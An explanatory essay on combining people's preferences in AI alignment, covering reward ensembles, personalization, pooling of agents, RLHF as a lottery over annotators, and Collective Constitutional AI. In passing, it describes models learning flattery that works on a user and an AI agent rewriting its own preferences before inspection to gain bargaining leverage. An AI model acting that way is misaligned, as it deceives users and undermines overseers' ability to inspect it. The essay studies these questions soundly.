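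The paper tests this on choices between chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators, measuring each person's welfare against a model that picks between two answers at random. Maximizing total utility, standard RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random picking did. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above it, but average welfare dropped more as the floor rose. The drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, as the example of the 101st person would suggest. The calculation assumes that a weighted sum of 15 features describes each person's preferences.

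### Matching the split of opinion

Another aim is to reproduce the disagreement itself. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers X and Y, the total weight of the models that score X above Y equals the share of people who prefer X. In the pet example, two reward models are enough. One has weight 0.55 and ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.45 and ranks them B, C, A.

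The method doesn't need to know who made each judgment, only how the votes on each pair split. It builds the set one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares instead of the majority's verdict.
2. Measure how far the set's predictions are from the actual shares.
3. Train the next model on those errors, add it to the set and readjust all the weights.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. If we drew k people at random, as in an opinion poll, and used their preferences as the reward models, the average squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

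Halpern and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, using Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Sets of two to four reward models predicted the vote shares better than any single model that picks a winner for each pair, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is easy to beat, however, because two reward models that always contradicted each other would predict an even split on every pair, which is more accurate than picking a winner wherever the majority is smaller than 75%. The stronger evidence is that the models in each set ranked new answers differently, which suggests that they had learned distinct preferences.

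The researchers also prove that a developer can remove outlier reward models without losing much calibration. But by their definition, an outlier must disagree with people at least twice as often as the best single reward model does. In one of their datasets, 63% of annotators sided with the majority on an average pair, so even a model that always matched the majority would disagree with a random annotator 37% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree at least 74% of the time, so almost no extreme view would count as one.

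Matching how a population splits on every pair of answers doesn't guarantee matching people's favourites. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. Every pair also splits 50 to 50 if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But the favourites are A and C in the first population, and B and C in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't distinguish such cases, and that a developer would need to ask people to rank several answers at once.

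Population-proportional alignment aims to give each answer as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons limit these shares, because anyone whose favourite is X prefers it to every rival. The share whose favourite is X is therefore at most the smallest share that prefers X to any one rival. In the pet example, these limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C. They add up to 100%, so each limit must be the exact share. In the population where every pair splits evenly, each answer's limit is 50%, which leaves many possible combinations of shares.

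Proportional rules give minorities a share of the answers but don't send those answers to the people who want them. If the 100 people in the pet example are also the users, a model that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time gives a random user their favourite 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% for a model that always gives A.

### Different answers for different people

Personalization means matching the answer to the user. Suppose half of all users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach 1. The table applies this to the pet example. It assumes that the developer optimizes the pooled reward strongly, and its max-min row uses the first utility table.

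| Rule | What the model gives | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Always B | 45% | 0% |
| Nash learning | Always A | 55% | 45% |
| Proportional | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 50.5% | 25% |
| Max-min | A 29% of the time, B 71% | 48% | 13% |
| Personalized | A to the 55, B to the 45 | 100% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the developer knows each user's taste. Training a separate model for each person would take more data than most users will ever provide. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, most methods therefore place users in a shared space with a few dimensions, estimate each user's position from a handful of choices, and adapt a common model to that position. Even this may help little, because in the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, a better model of the whole group's tastes improved predictions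 more than personal information did.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, personalize by group, which requires only one comparison per person. Groups can overlap, so one user might be young, a parent and an expert. Each group has its own lottery over answers, and a user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all their groups. When a user picks the winner of a comparison, the lotteries of all their groups shift towards that answer, and groups whose lotteries do better than the mixture gain weight.

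The guarantee is that no fixed lottery would beat the trained policy by much within any group. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but small groups require more people in total. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the worst-case distortion is the same as for ordinary Nash learning. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

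Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They scored each method by its worst-served group, with groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Their method had a distortion of 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees would have given the worst-served group about 8% more satisfaction. Ordinary Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving all four coffees equally often without any learning. Compared with that equal mix, ordinary Nash learning raised average satisfaction by making several groups worse off.

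In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The grouped method scored 1.07 and ordinary Nash learning scored 1.36. Both experiments are small. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, partly after looking at the data, and the personas' ratings are a model's predictions of what such people would like.

Personalization also gives users more of what they already think. In their paper on ensembles, Halpern and colleagues prefer a handful of reward models partly because they fear that tailoring answers to individuals would create echo chambers. The evidence on sycophancy supports this worry, since a model trained on one person's immediate ratings will learn which flattery works on that person.

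A model can avoid guessing by showing several answers. With a calibrated set of reward models, it could generate one answer for each and present them side by side or merge them into a single statement. This suits people who want to understand a dispute, but it takes longer to read and doesn't help an agent that must take a single action, such as buying a plane ticket.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

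Rules that mirror opinion don't settle questions where everyone needs the same answer, and they can do harm there. Disagreement about facts is mostly error. If 10% of annotators believed a false claim about a vaccine, a proportional model would repeat it to one user in ten. Majority labels make more sense for such questions, and expert labels are better still.

A lottery is also a poor way to decide what a model may help with, because users can ask again. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time to reflect a 95 to 5 split of opinion. Someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting help at least once, so the policy comes close to allowing the request. Limits that protect other people need to be the same for every person and every attempt. Setting a floor for those who would be harmed is a reasonable way to draw such limits, but giving every group a veto is not, as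 the example of the 101st person showed.

Nash learning is a good candidate when a group must share one outcome and its members have similar stakes, as when a city chooses the tone of its official chatbot, because it follows the majority and ignores hopeless alternatives. If some people have much more to lose, as with advice about Pell Grants, the developer needs utilities and a floor. Private matters such as the length and tone of an answer call for personalization, and story ideas call for sampling from several reward models. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring public opinion, though they warn that apparently neutral wording can also be biased.

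People will disagree about which kind of question they are facing. In the pet example, many of the 45 who put B first would probably say that how they train a dog is their own business. Many of the 55 would reply that the dog is affected too and has no vote.

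## Weighted mixtures of agents and the objections to them

The rules described so far combine people's opinions about answers. A developer could instead build an agent for each person or group, meaning a policy that assigns a probability to every outcome, and then combine the agents using weights. "A weighted mixture of agents" can refer to at least three constructions, and an objection that succeeds against one may not apply to another.

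### Three ways to combine two agents

Suppose a system has to produce X, Y or Z, and two agents each have a weight of ½. Acting alone, the first agent would produce X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25.

A lottery draws one agent according to weight and lets it act. Over many draws, the system's probability for each outcome o is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling:

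P(o) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(o)

Random dictatorship is the special case in which whichever agent the lottery draws always produces its favourite outcome.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the agents' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, X and Y each get √(0.70 × 0.05), or about 0.187, and Z gets 0.25. Dividing by their total of 0.624 gives 30%, 30% and 40%.

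The third construction is a single agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) defines an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. With these utilities, the weighted sum is −1.68 for both X and Y and −1.39 for Z, so the single agent produces Z every time.

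| Construction | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (linear pooling) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Maximizing the weighted sum | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two are closely related. A logarithmic pool gives each outcome a probability proportional to e raised to its summed utility. Multiplying those sums by 10 before exponentiating, as strong reward training would, raises Z's probability from 40% to 90%.

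Both agents give Z 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 40%. That would be an odd way to combine two forecasts, but it makes sense if the numbers express what the agents want, because Z is the outcome that neither agent shuns. The result also depends on how finely the system describes the outcomes. If it lists only "Z" and "not Z", the two agents agree completely and the logarithmic pool gives Z 25%. Linear pooling gives Z 25% either way. In a logarithmic pool, an agent can also veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, however small that agent's weight.

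### The lost compromise

Suppose half of a population values X at 1 and Y at 0, the other half values X at 0 and Y at 1, and everyone values Z at 0.9. Random dictatorship never chooses Z, because Z is nobody's favourite, so everyone's expected value is 0.5. Always choosing Z would give everyone 0.9. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two halves' values chooses Z as long as neither half has more than 90% of the weight.

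Defenders of lotteries reply that the agents can bargain before the draw. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed this idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In their "moral parliament", each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, the delegates negotiate and vote, and the parliament follows a ballot drawn at random. In the example, the two sides could agree to vote for Z.

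They would have to bind themselves, though. The table shows what each side expects, with the first side's result given first.

| | Second side votes Z | Second side votes Y |
|---|---|---|
| First side votes Z | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.95 |
| First side votes X | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each side gains 0.05 by going back to its favourite, whatever the other side does. If both do, they are back at 0.5. A developer who runs the delegates as software can enforce the deal, but separate companies or governments would need another way to hold each other to it.

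### Whether everyone can gain by joining

Lee and colleagues ask a stricter question: can agents combine so that each does at least as well, by its own utilities, as it would by acting alone? Agent i's gain from joining a pool P is

Gᵢ = Σ [P(o) − Pᵢ(o)] × ln Pᵢ(o)

where the sum runs over outcomes. They prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A short proof works by adding up the gains.

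The total weighted gain is the sum, over all outcomes o and agents i, of wᵢ × [P(o) − Pᵢ(o)] × ln Pᵢ(o).

For each outcome o, P(o) is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities, so the weighted gaps P(o) − Pᵢ(o) add up to zero. Subtracting ln P(o), which is the same for every agent, from each ln Pᵢ(o) therefore leaves the total unchanged.

**Check the signs.** If an agent gives the outcome a higher probability than the pool does, the first bracket is negative and the difference in logarithms is positive. If it gives a lower one, the signs swap. Every term is therefore zero or negative, and all of them are zero only if the agents are identical. Unless they are, the weighted total is below zero, so at least one member loses. ∎

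The proof assumes that every member has some weight. Logarithmic pooling does no better when there are only two outcomes. An agent that gives the first outcome probability x gains (p − x) × ln(x / (1 − x)) from a pool that gives it probability p, so the agent gains only if the pool gives the agent's favoured outcome more probability than the agent does. Since p lies between the two agents' probabilities, the agent with the lower x gains only if its x is above ½, and the agent with the higher x gains only if its x is below ½, so they can't both gain.

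Three outcomes are enough for every agent to gain from pooling. For example, two agents might assign X, Y and Z probabilities of (0.19, 0.01, 0.80) and (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). Their logarithmic pool gives X and Y about 5% each and Z 90%, which raises each agent's expected score from −0.540 to −0.509. Linear pooling would lower it to −0.805. Pooling doesn't always help, and in the first example both agents lose under either method. Lee and colleagues also prove that some groups can't all gain under any choice of weights. Even when an agent that represents several smaller agents is better off in the pool, one of those smaller agents can be worse off.

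This is a weaker argument against lotteries than it first appears. The baseline is acting alone, which means having the whole system to oneself, and people who share an AI system with millions of others don't have that option. The gains from logarithmic pooling also come from reducing randomness. All members can gain only if the pool is less random than each of them, and an agent can become less random on its own. In the three-outcome example, an agent that always produced Z by itself would score −0.22, better than the pool.

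### Alice, Bob and the cake

Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, has a separate objection to maximizing a weighted sum: once two parties have merged into such an agent, nothing in it protects either party's interests. For example, Alice and Bob each have a utility proportional to the amount of cake they eat. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent, and the smallest incentive can tip it either way. They could toss a coin to decide who gets the higher weight, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

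Critics reply that if Alice and Bob really value cake this way, they should welcome the indifferent agent. Suppose a day's budget buys twelve slices for whoever is cheaper to serve that day or eight for the other, and each is cheaper half of the time. Splitting the budget gives each of them five slices a day on average, while spending it all on the cheaper person gives each of them six. If the second slice is worth less than the first, as it is for most people, maximizing the sum favours sharing, as in the earlier square-root example. The critics also argue, like the LessWrong essay on Harsanyi's theorem, that an agent that maximizes anything other than such a sum can leave everyone worse off.

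Ngo accepts the arithmetic but doubts that real parties could carry out the deal. Both would want to overstate how cheap they are to serve or how badly they need cake. Whoever learned that no more cake was coming would want to leave. Alice's friends could sell the merged agent cake at a discount on condition that Alice ate it, which would divert Bob's share of the money. Ngo compares this to a marriage. One spouse could make all the decisions while taking the other's wishes fully into account, and the couple's actions would never conflict. Most couples still prefer that both keep some power, even though this makes them somewhat inconsistent.

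Ngo's alternative, called coalitional agency, has the parties agree on a way of making decisions instead of on a single utility function. They might divide up the types of decision, draw lots, vote, or let one party divide the options and the other choose. Such procedures also cover situations that nobody foresaw when making the agreement. In a fuller version, the parties would settle their beliefs through an internal prediction market, choose plans by auction and settle their values by voting. The theory is a sketch, and Ngo concedes that such procedures are hard to design and that it is hard to say what the resulting agent believes or wants.

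One critic suggests that AI systems could avoid the problem of trust by building a successor together and inspecting its code as they go. Ngo answers that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network doesn't. An agent might also rewrite its own preferences before the inspection to strengthen its bargaining position.

The objection is strongest when the members can walk away or hide information, as when two countries consider owning an AI system together. Users of a commercial chatbot can't bargain over its design, so a company that computes a weighted sum for them needs them to report their preferences honestly but not to trust one another.

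### Exaggeration and its price

People can gain by exaggerating their preferences under a weighted sum, and the earlier methods of rescaling reduce this incentive but don't eliminate it. Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying. A person's report matters only if the lottery draws that person, and the system then follows the report exactly, so a false report can only get them something they like less. This holds for any weights, provided the developer fixes them before collecting the reports.

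Bargaining brings back the incentive to exaggerate. In the example with X, Y and Z, the first side could pretend to value Z at 0.4 instead of 0.9. Choosing Z every time would then appear to leave it worse off than no deal, so it could hold out for X 25% of the time and Z 75%. The first side would really get 0.925 and the second 0.675, which is still better than the 0.5 the second side would get without a deal. Trading votes recovers the lost compromise, but it gives the parties a reason to start from extreme positions. A lottery over agents therefore has trouble securing honest reports and finding good compromises at the same time.

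Getting people to report their preferences honestly can also reduce total welfare when their stakes differ. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 if a model gives answer A instead of B, and 10 people each gain 10 from B instead of A. B is better in total, by 100 to 90. Random dictatorship gives A 90% of the time, which is worse in total than tossing a coin. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best achievable welfare, whatever its weights, as long as more than one person's welfare counts. In the bad cases, a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

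### Agents that disagree about the facts

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, but neither cares about the colour.

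If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this plan, but no robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights will follow it. Such a robot gives Alice everything if her weight is above two-thirds, halves the cake if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Bob everything if her weight is below one-third. At the exact boundaries, one of them still gets no more than 20, however the robot breaks ties.

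A plan made for several people is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that an agent's plan meets this standard only if the agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed, so the weights shift over time. The result first appeared in Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

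Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%, and they start with equal weights. In calculating expected value, Alice discounts whatever the agent plans for a rainy day to 90% of its value, and Bob discounts it to 10%. The best joint plan for a rainy day therefore gives Alice a weight of ½ × 0.9 and Bob ½ × 0.1, so after rain the agent favours Alice by 9 to 1. If they make the same forecasts for the next day, more rain raises the ratio to 81 to 1, while a dry day returns them to equal weights.

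The weights change by the same arithmetic as beliefs updated on evidence, but they determine how much the agent serves each party's interests, not how likely each party is to be right. In effect, the agent settles a bet that the two made when they set it up. If they had held the same beliefs, they would have given each observation the same probability, the weights would never have changed, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would be correct.

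Economists have long distrusted agreements like the one about the cake. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 between them, but one will get 30 and the other nothing. Halving the cake would have produced 40 in total. They agree on the plan only because they have different beliefs about the cake. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, credit Philippe Mongin with diagnosing this in 1997 as "spurious unanimity", in which differences in what people want and what they believe cancel out and leave an agreement with no sound basis. The agreement between the two men who each expected to win their duel has the same fault.

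One remedy is to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree about the probabilities involved. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group that follows this rule maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of people's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante argue that even this condition allows bad agreements, because people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information the others have. Suppose two coins lie under two cups, and Ann has looked under one cup and Bob under the other. Both put the chance that the coins match at 50%, so both would accept a bet that pays 3 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, even though they could work out the result by sharing what they saw.

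Pivato and Tchouante instead apply unanimity only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as whether a distant decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature will be even. This is enough to show that the collective should maximize a weighted sum of utilities, but it leaves open what the collective should believe. They regard the weights as an ethical question and the beliefs as a question of knowledge, and see no reason to settle both with one theorem.

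*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that spurious unanimity can occur even when people hold identical but imprecise beliefs. For example, two politicians might both think that a state of the world has between a 20% and an 80% chance of occurring. A reform would give one of them 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and give the other −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. Each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability in that range, so both decline to judge the status quo at least as good, even though the reform loses 40 in total in either state.

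Shifting weights are reasonable in a contract between parties who know that they are betting and can bear to lose. They would be a poor way to run an assistant for the public, which would give less and less weight to anyone whose forecasts were bad, even on matters where their interests have nothing to do with forecasting. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, argues that if the agent knows more than the people it serves, letting them bet on their mistaken beliefs leaves them worse off overall, and suggests bringing their beliefs together instead.

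### Agents with different patience

Fixed weights also fail when people agree on all the facts but discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives the example of a person whose interests in work and in play act like two agents. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but play loses half its value for each day it lies in the future, while work loses only a tenth. With equal weights, the sum gives these values:

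| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day. The next morning, the same calculation with the same weights gives the same answer, so the person ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan.

Pitis proves that fixed weights cannot avoid this problem in general if the combined agent sticks to its plans, follows expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are. The solution is to multiply each member's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

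This fixes the inconsistency by shifting the weight toward the most patient member over time. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work. If the members were people instead of moods, an impatient user would soon have almost no say in what the assistant did. The agent would also keep acting on what its members wanted on the first day, even if they later changed their minds.

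Pitis's compromise, "historical discounting", gradually shifts the weights back towards current preferences. In one test, the person slowly comes to value an occasional day off. An agent that always follows its first plan plays once and then works for ever, which scores 3.200 by the first day's preferences. An agent that uses historical discounting plays once, works for 14 days and then takes every tenth day off. Its plan takes later preferences into account and scores 3.105 by the first day's preferences, about 3% less.

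A developer could avoid the problem by imposing one discount rate on everybody, just as imposing one set of probabilities removes the bets. Either step restores fixed weights, but the system then serves the preferences people would have if they shared the developer's patience or beliefs.

### Pooled training as a lottery over annotators

Ordinary RLHF is closer to a mixture of agents than it looks. *Algorithmic Impact* draws this connection by describing a model in terms of what it delivers to people rather than its parameters. Suppose a model decides which of two patients receives a kidney. The first would gain five more years of life from it than the second, who has waited three years longer. Choosing the first patient delivers 2.5 more years of life and 1.5 fewer years of waiting than a coin toss would on average. The model's impact is the average of these differences over all the choices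 it will face.

If each person's values are a weighted sum of the features, their welfare is the impact on each feature multiplied by its weight, added together. Someone who values a year of life at 1 and a year of waiting at 2 counts the kidney decision as a loss of 0.5. All achievable impacts lie in the impact space, a region with flat sides and no dents. Finding the best model for any weighting of people means finding the point in this region furthest in a given direction, which is a standard problem in economics and engineering. Finding the best parameters directly is much harder, because welfare isn't a simple function of them.

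The paper uses this to work out what a pooled reward is equivalent to. If the training comparisons are the same mix of choices that the model will face in use, the fitted model gives every person the same average welfare as drawing, for each choice, one of the annotators who labelled it and doing what that annotator would do. This procedure is random dictatorship if annotators always choose the same way when shown the same pair and each supplies the same share of the labels on every pair. The developer does not have to keep thousands of separate agents, because a single model can match the effects of the random draw exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

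If the shares differ from pair to pair, the result belongs to a wider family of rules that the paper calls voting by issues. A separate vote settles each choice the model will face, and people say only which side they prefer, not how strongly. The rule may follow the majority, follow a random voter or do something in between, as long as extra support never hurts an option. Voters never gain by lying under these rules. Gibbard's theorem allowed far fewer rules with this property because it covered every possible pattern of preferences, whereas the paper assumes that values are weighted sums of features.

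Real annotators are inconsistent, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate. If an annotator mildly prefers one answer and would honestly pick it 73% of the time, picking it every time moves the pooled score further their way. The paper proves that when choices are noisy, annotators always benefit from overstating their preferences. The match with a lottery also requires the model to choose with the probabilities the fitted scores predict. Training that pushes the model harder towards high scores breaks this match by amplifying the majority's choice.

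The paper applies the theory to people's recorded choices in four settings: kidney allocation, a charity's distribution of donated food, answers from language models, and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups. For each setting, the table shows how well weighted sums of features predicted choices not used in the fitting, how people's preferences mainly differed, and how much welfare a developer would lose by assuming weighted sums if people's values were curved.

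| Setting | Choices predicted correctly | Main difference between people | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | How strongly they care | 1.1% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | How strongly they care | 0.9% |
| Answers from language models | 74.5% | Which side they favour | 4.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | Which side they favour | 1.7% |

In all four settings, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, and less where majorities were larger. When people chose consistently, it also spread welfare more evenly than maximizing total welfare or ordinary RLHF did. None of the settings showed the disastrous pattern in which a few people with intense preferences face a mildly opposed majority. These results are encouraging for lotteries, but the food data came from only 19 people, and the trolley model predicted only 60% of choices, when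 guessing would get half, so it did not capture much of what those people value. In the kidney data, people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the questions they saw twice, so no model could have predicted their answers perfectly.

### Who sets the weights, and who counts as a member

Each of these constructions takes the weights as given. If every agent has equal weight, duplicating an agent gives its preferences more influence. In the first example, adding a copy of the agent that favours X raises the chance of X from 37.5% to 48% under linear pooling and from 30% to 44% under logarithmic pooling. Duplication is a serious worry when the members are accounts, organizations or AI agents, which somebody can create by the thousand, but a minor one when they are citizens with one ballot each.

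Copying an agent doesn't change the result if the copies split the original's weight. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under logarithmic pooling, the overall result stays the same when a developer replaces an agent with any set of different agents whose own pool reproduces it, as long as the new agents share the old agent's weight. The same is true of linear pooling, because an average of averages is still an average. The difficulty is that somebody first has to decide which agents are parts of one member and which are separate members.

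Changing a weight may also do less than people expect. Lee and colleagues apply their model to the personas inside a language model, such as a helpful one and a hostile one. They prove that if training raises the helpful persona's weight without lowering the weights of similar personas, and keeps the model's overall behaviour close to where it started, then the weight of some opposing persona must rise to cancel the change. Likewise, a developer who promised a neglected group of users more weight but kept the model's behaviour almost the same would have given them very little.

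Rules about outcomes can set the weights indirectly, as the welfare floors described earlier do. *Algorithmic Impact* also describes a rule with the opposite effect, which limits how much everyone else may lose to serve any one person. It lowers the relative weight of a person whose wishes would burden the rest heavily. Another rule allows a personal loss only when the gain to society is large enough to justify it. The 101st person in the earlier max-min example, who wanted the answer without warnings, would gain influence under a floor and lose it under a limit on others' losses.

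In pooled RLHF, the labelling process sets the weights. If the mix of questions is the same for everyone, an annotator who labels 2,000 comparisons has twenty times the weight of one who labels 100, and a country where the company recruits nobody has no weight. The weights depend on who applied for the work, who passed the screening test and how many hours they had to spare.

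## What makes an aggregation procedure democratic

A company could correct the weights in its labelling process by recruiting a proper sample of the public and publishing the rule that combines their judgments. The public would still not be in charge, because the company would have picked the questions and could ignore the answers. Political theorists disagree about what makes a procedure democratic, but four tests cover most of what they argue about:

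- **Participation:** who takes part, and who selects them?
- **Agenda:** who decides which questions they answer?
- **Reasons:** do people hear why others disagree, and can they change their minds?
- **Power:** does the developer have to act on the result?

### Accurate polls and fair formulas

A poll can estimate public opinion very well and still fail most of these tests. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) calculates how many judgments a developer needs for a sample to represent a population. In the simplest version, each judgment is one random person's answer to one random yes-or-no question, and the model can learn only certain patterns of answers. A more flexible model needs more judgments, and halving the permitted error takes a little over four times as many. If the sample is large enough, a model that matches the sample's majorities as closely as possible will fall short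 of the best achievable agreement with the population by at most twice the permitted error.

This assumes that questions appear in proportion to their importance, so somebody has to decide how important each one is. If a developer never asks about Pell Grants, its estimate of public opinion will leave them out, however precise it is on everything else.

Precision is also a poor argument for bringing people together. If 55% of the public prefer answer A to answer B in the pet example, a random sample of 1,000 people has a majority for A 99.9% of the time, compared with only about 82% for a random assembly of 100. The case for an assembly has to rest on its members learning about the problem and answering one another. Polls on AI regulation, however, give only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

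A fair formula isn't enough to make a procedure democratic either. Random dictatorship gives every voter the same chance of deciding and no reason to lie, but a company could run it on ballots from only its own staff. These properties describe how a rule treats the ballots it receives, whoever cast them.

### What people are owed beyond a count

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that alignment requires principles that people widely regard as fair, reached by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and that it doesn't require finding the true moral theory. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took this further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two common targets for alignment, following the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties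 and don't offer those parties a justification they could accept despite their different values. They would instead align AI systems with the principles produced by a fair process.

The college-admissions chatbot shows the difference this makes. Most of its users would rather not read about Pell Grants, so a majority vote would leave them out. Summing utilities might favor either choice, depending on how many users are poor students. But if a poor student has a claim to hear about the aid, the developer owes that student a good reason for leaving it out, and the fact that most other users found it tedious is not one.

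Tan and colleagues reach a similar position from their criticism of preferences. They want a system's stakeholders to negotiate standards suited to its social role, so an AI tutor and an AI medical adviser would follow different standards. This would remove the need to compute the preferences of humanity as a whole.

But negotiations can fail. The 55 people and the 45 people in the pet example could talk for a week, understand each other perfectly, and still disagree about whether anyone may ever hit a dog. Requiring unanimity would give each of them a veto, which favours whatever the model already does. Groups that deliberate therefore often finish with a vote, and the earlier theorems about voting rules apply to it. Discussion can also favour confident and high-status speakers, whereas a ballot counts everyone equally. Gabriel and Keeling's argument gives a good reason to look at what happens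 before the vote, but groups will often still need to hold one.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but it left out people who had never heard of generative AI, and the survey company could not track race.

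Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so, a reason that would not apply to today's AI agents, which can send emails.

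The rule for selecting principles starts by grouping people who vote alike. The algorithm found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

Score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 72% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups, or another combination with the same product. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

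*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because a majority of participants can't get a statement through if either group opposes it. But this protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If 5% of each group object to a statement that everyone else supports, it scores 0.90 and goes in, however badly it affects the objectors. The two groups also count equally despite their different sizes, and the statements could rank differently if the algorithm found three groups instead of two.

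Contested statements drop out. If the two groups were the 55 and the 45 from the pet example, "never explain physical discipline" and its opposite would both score zero. Most statements that participants voted on were less divisive. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points. The resulting constitution therefore records what nearly everybody accepts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the trade-offs between principles to the model.

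They trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but judged Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons.

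Anthropic's model matched the political opinions of Americans across the spectrum better than the model trained on the public's constitution did, by two to three percentage points. This is probably because the public's constitution asked for impartiality, so the model trained on it more often declined to give political opinions. The public apparently did not want a chatbot to behave like them, and a developer who had trained the model to mirror opinion polls would have missed that preference.

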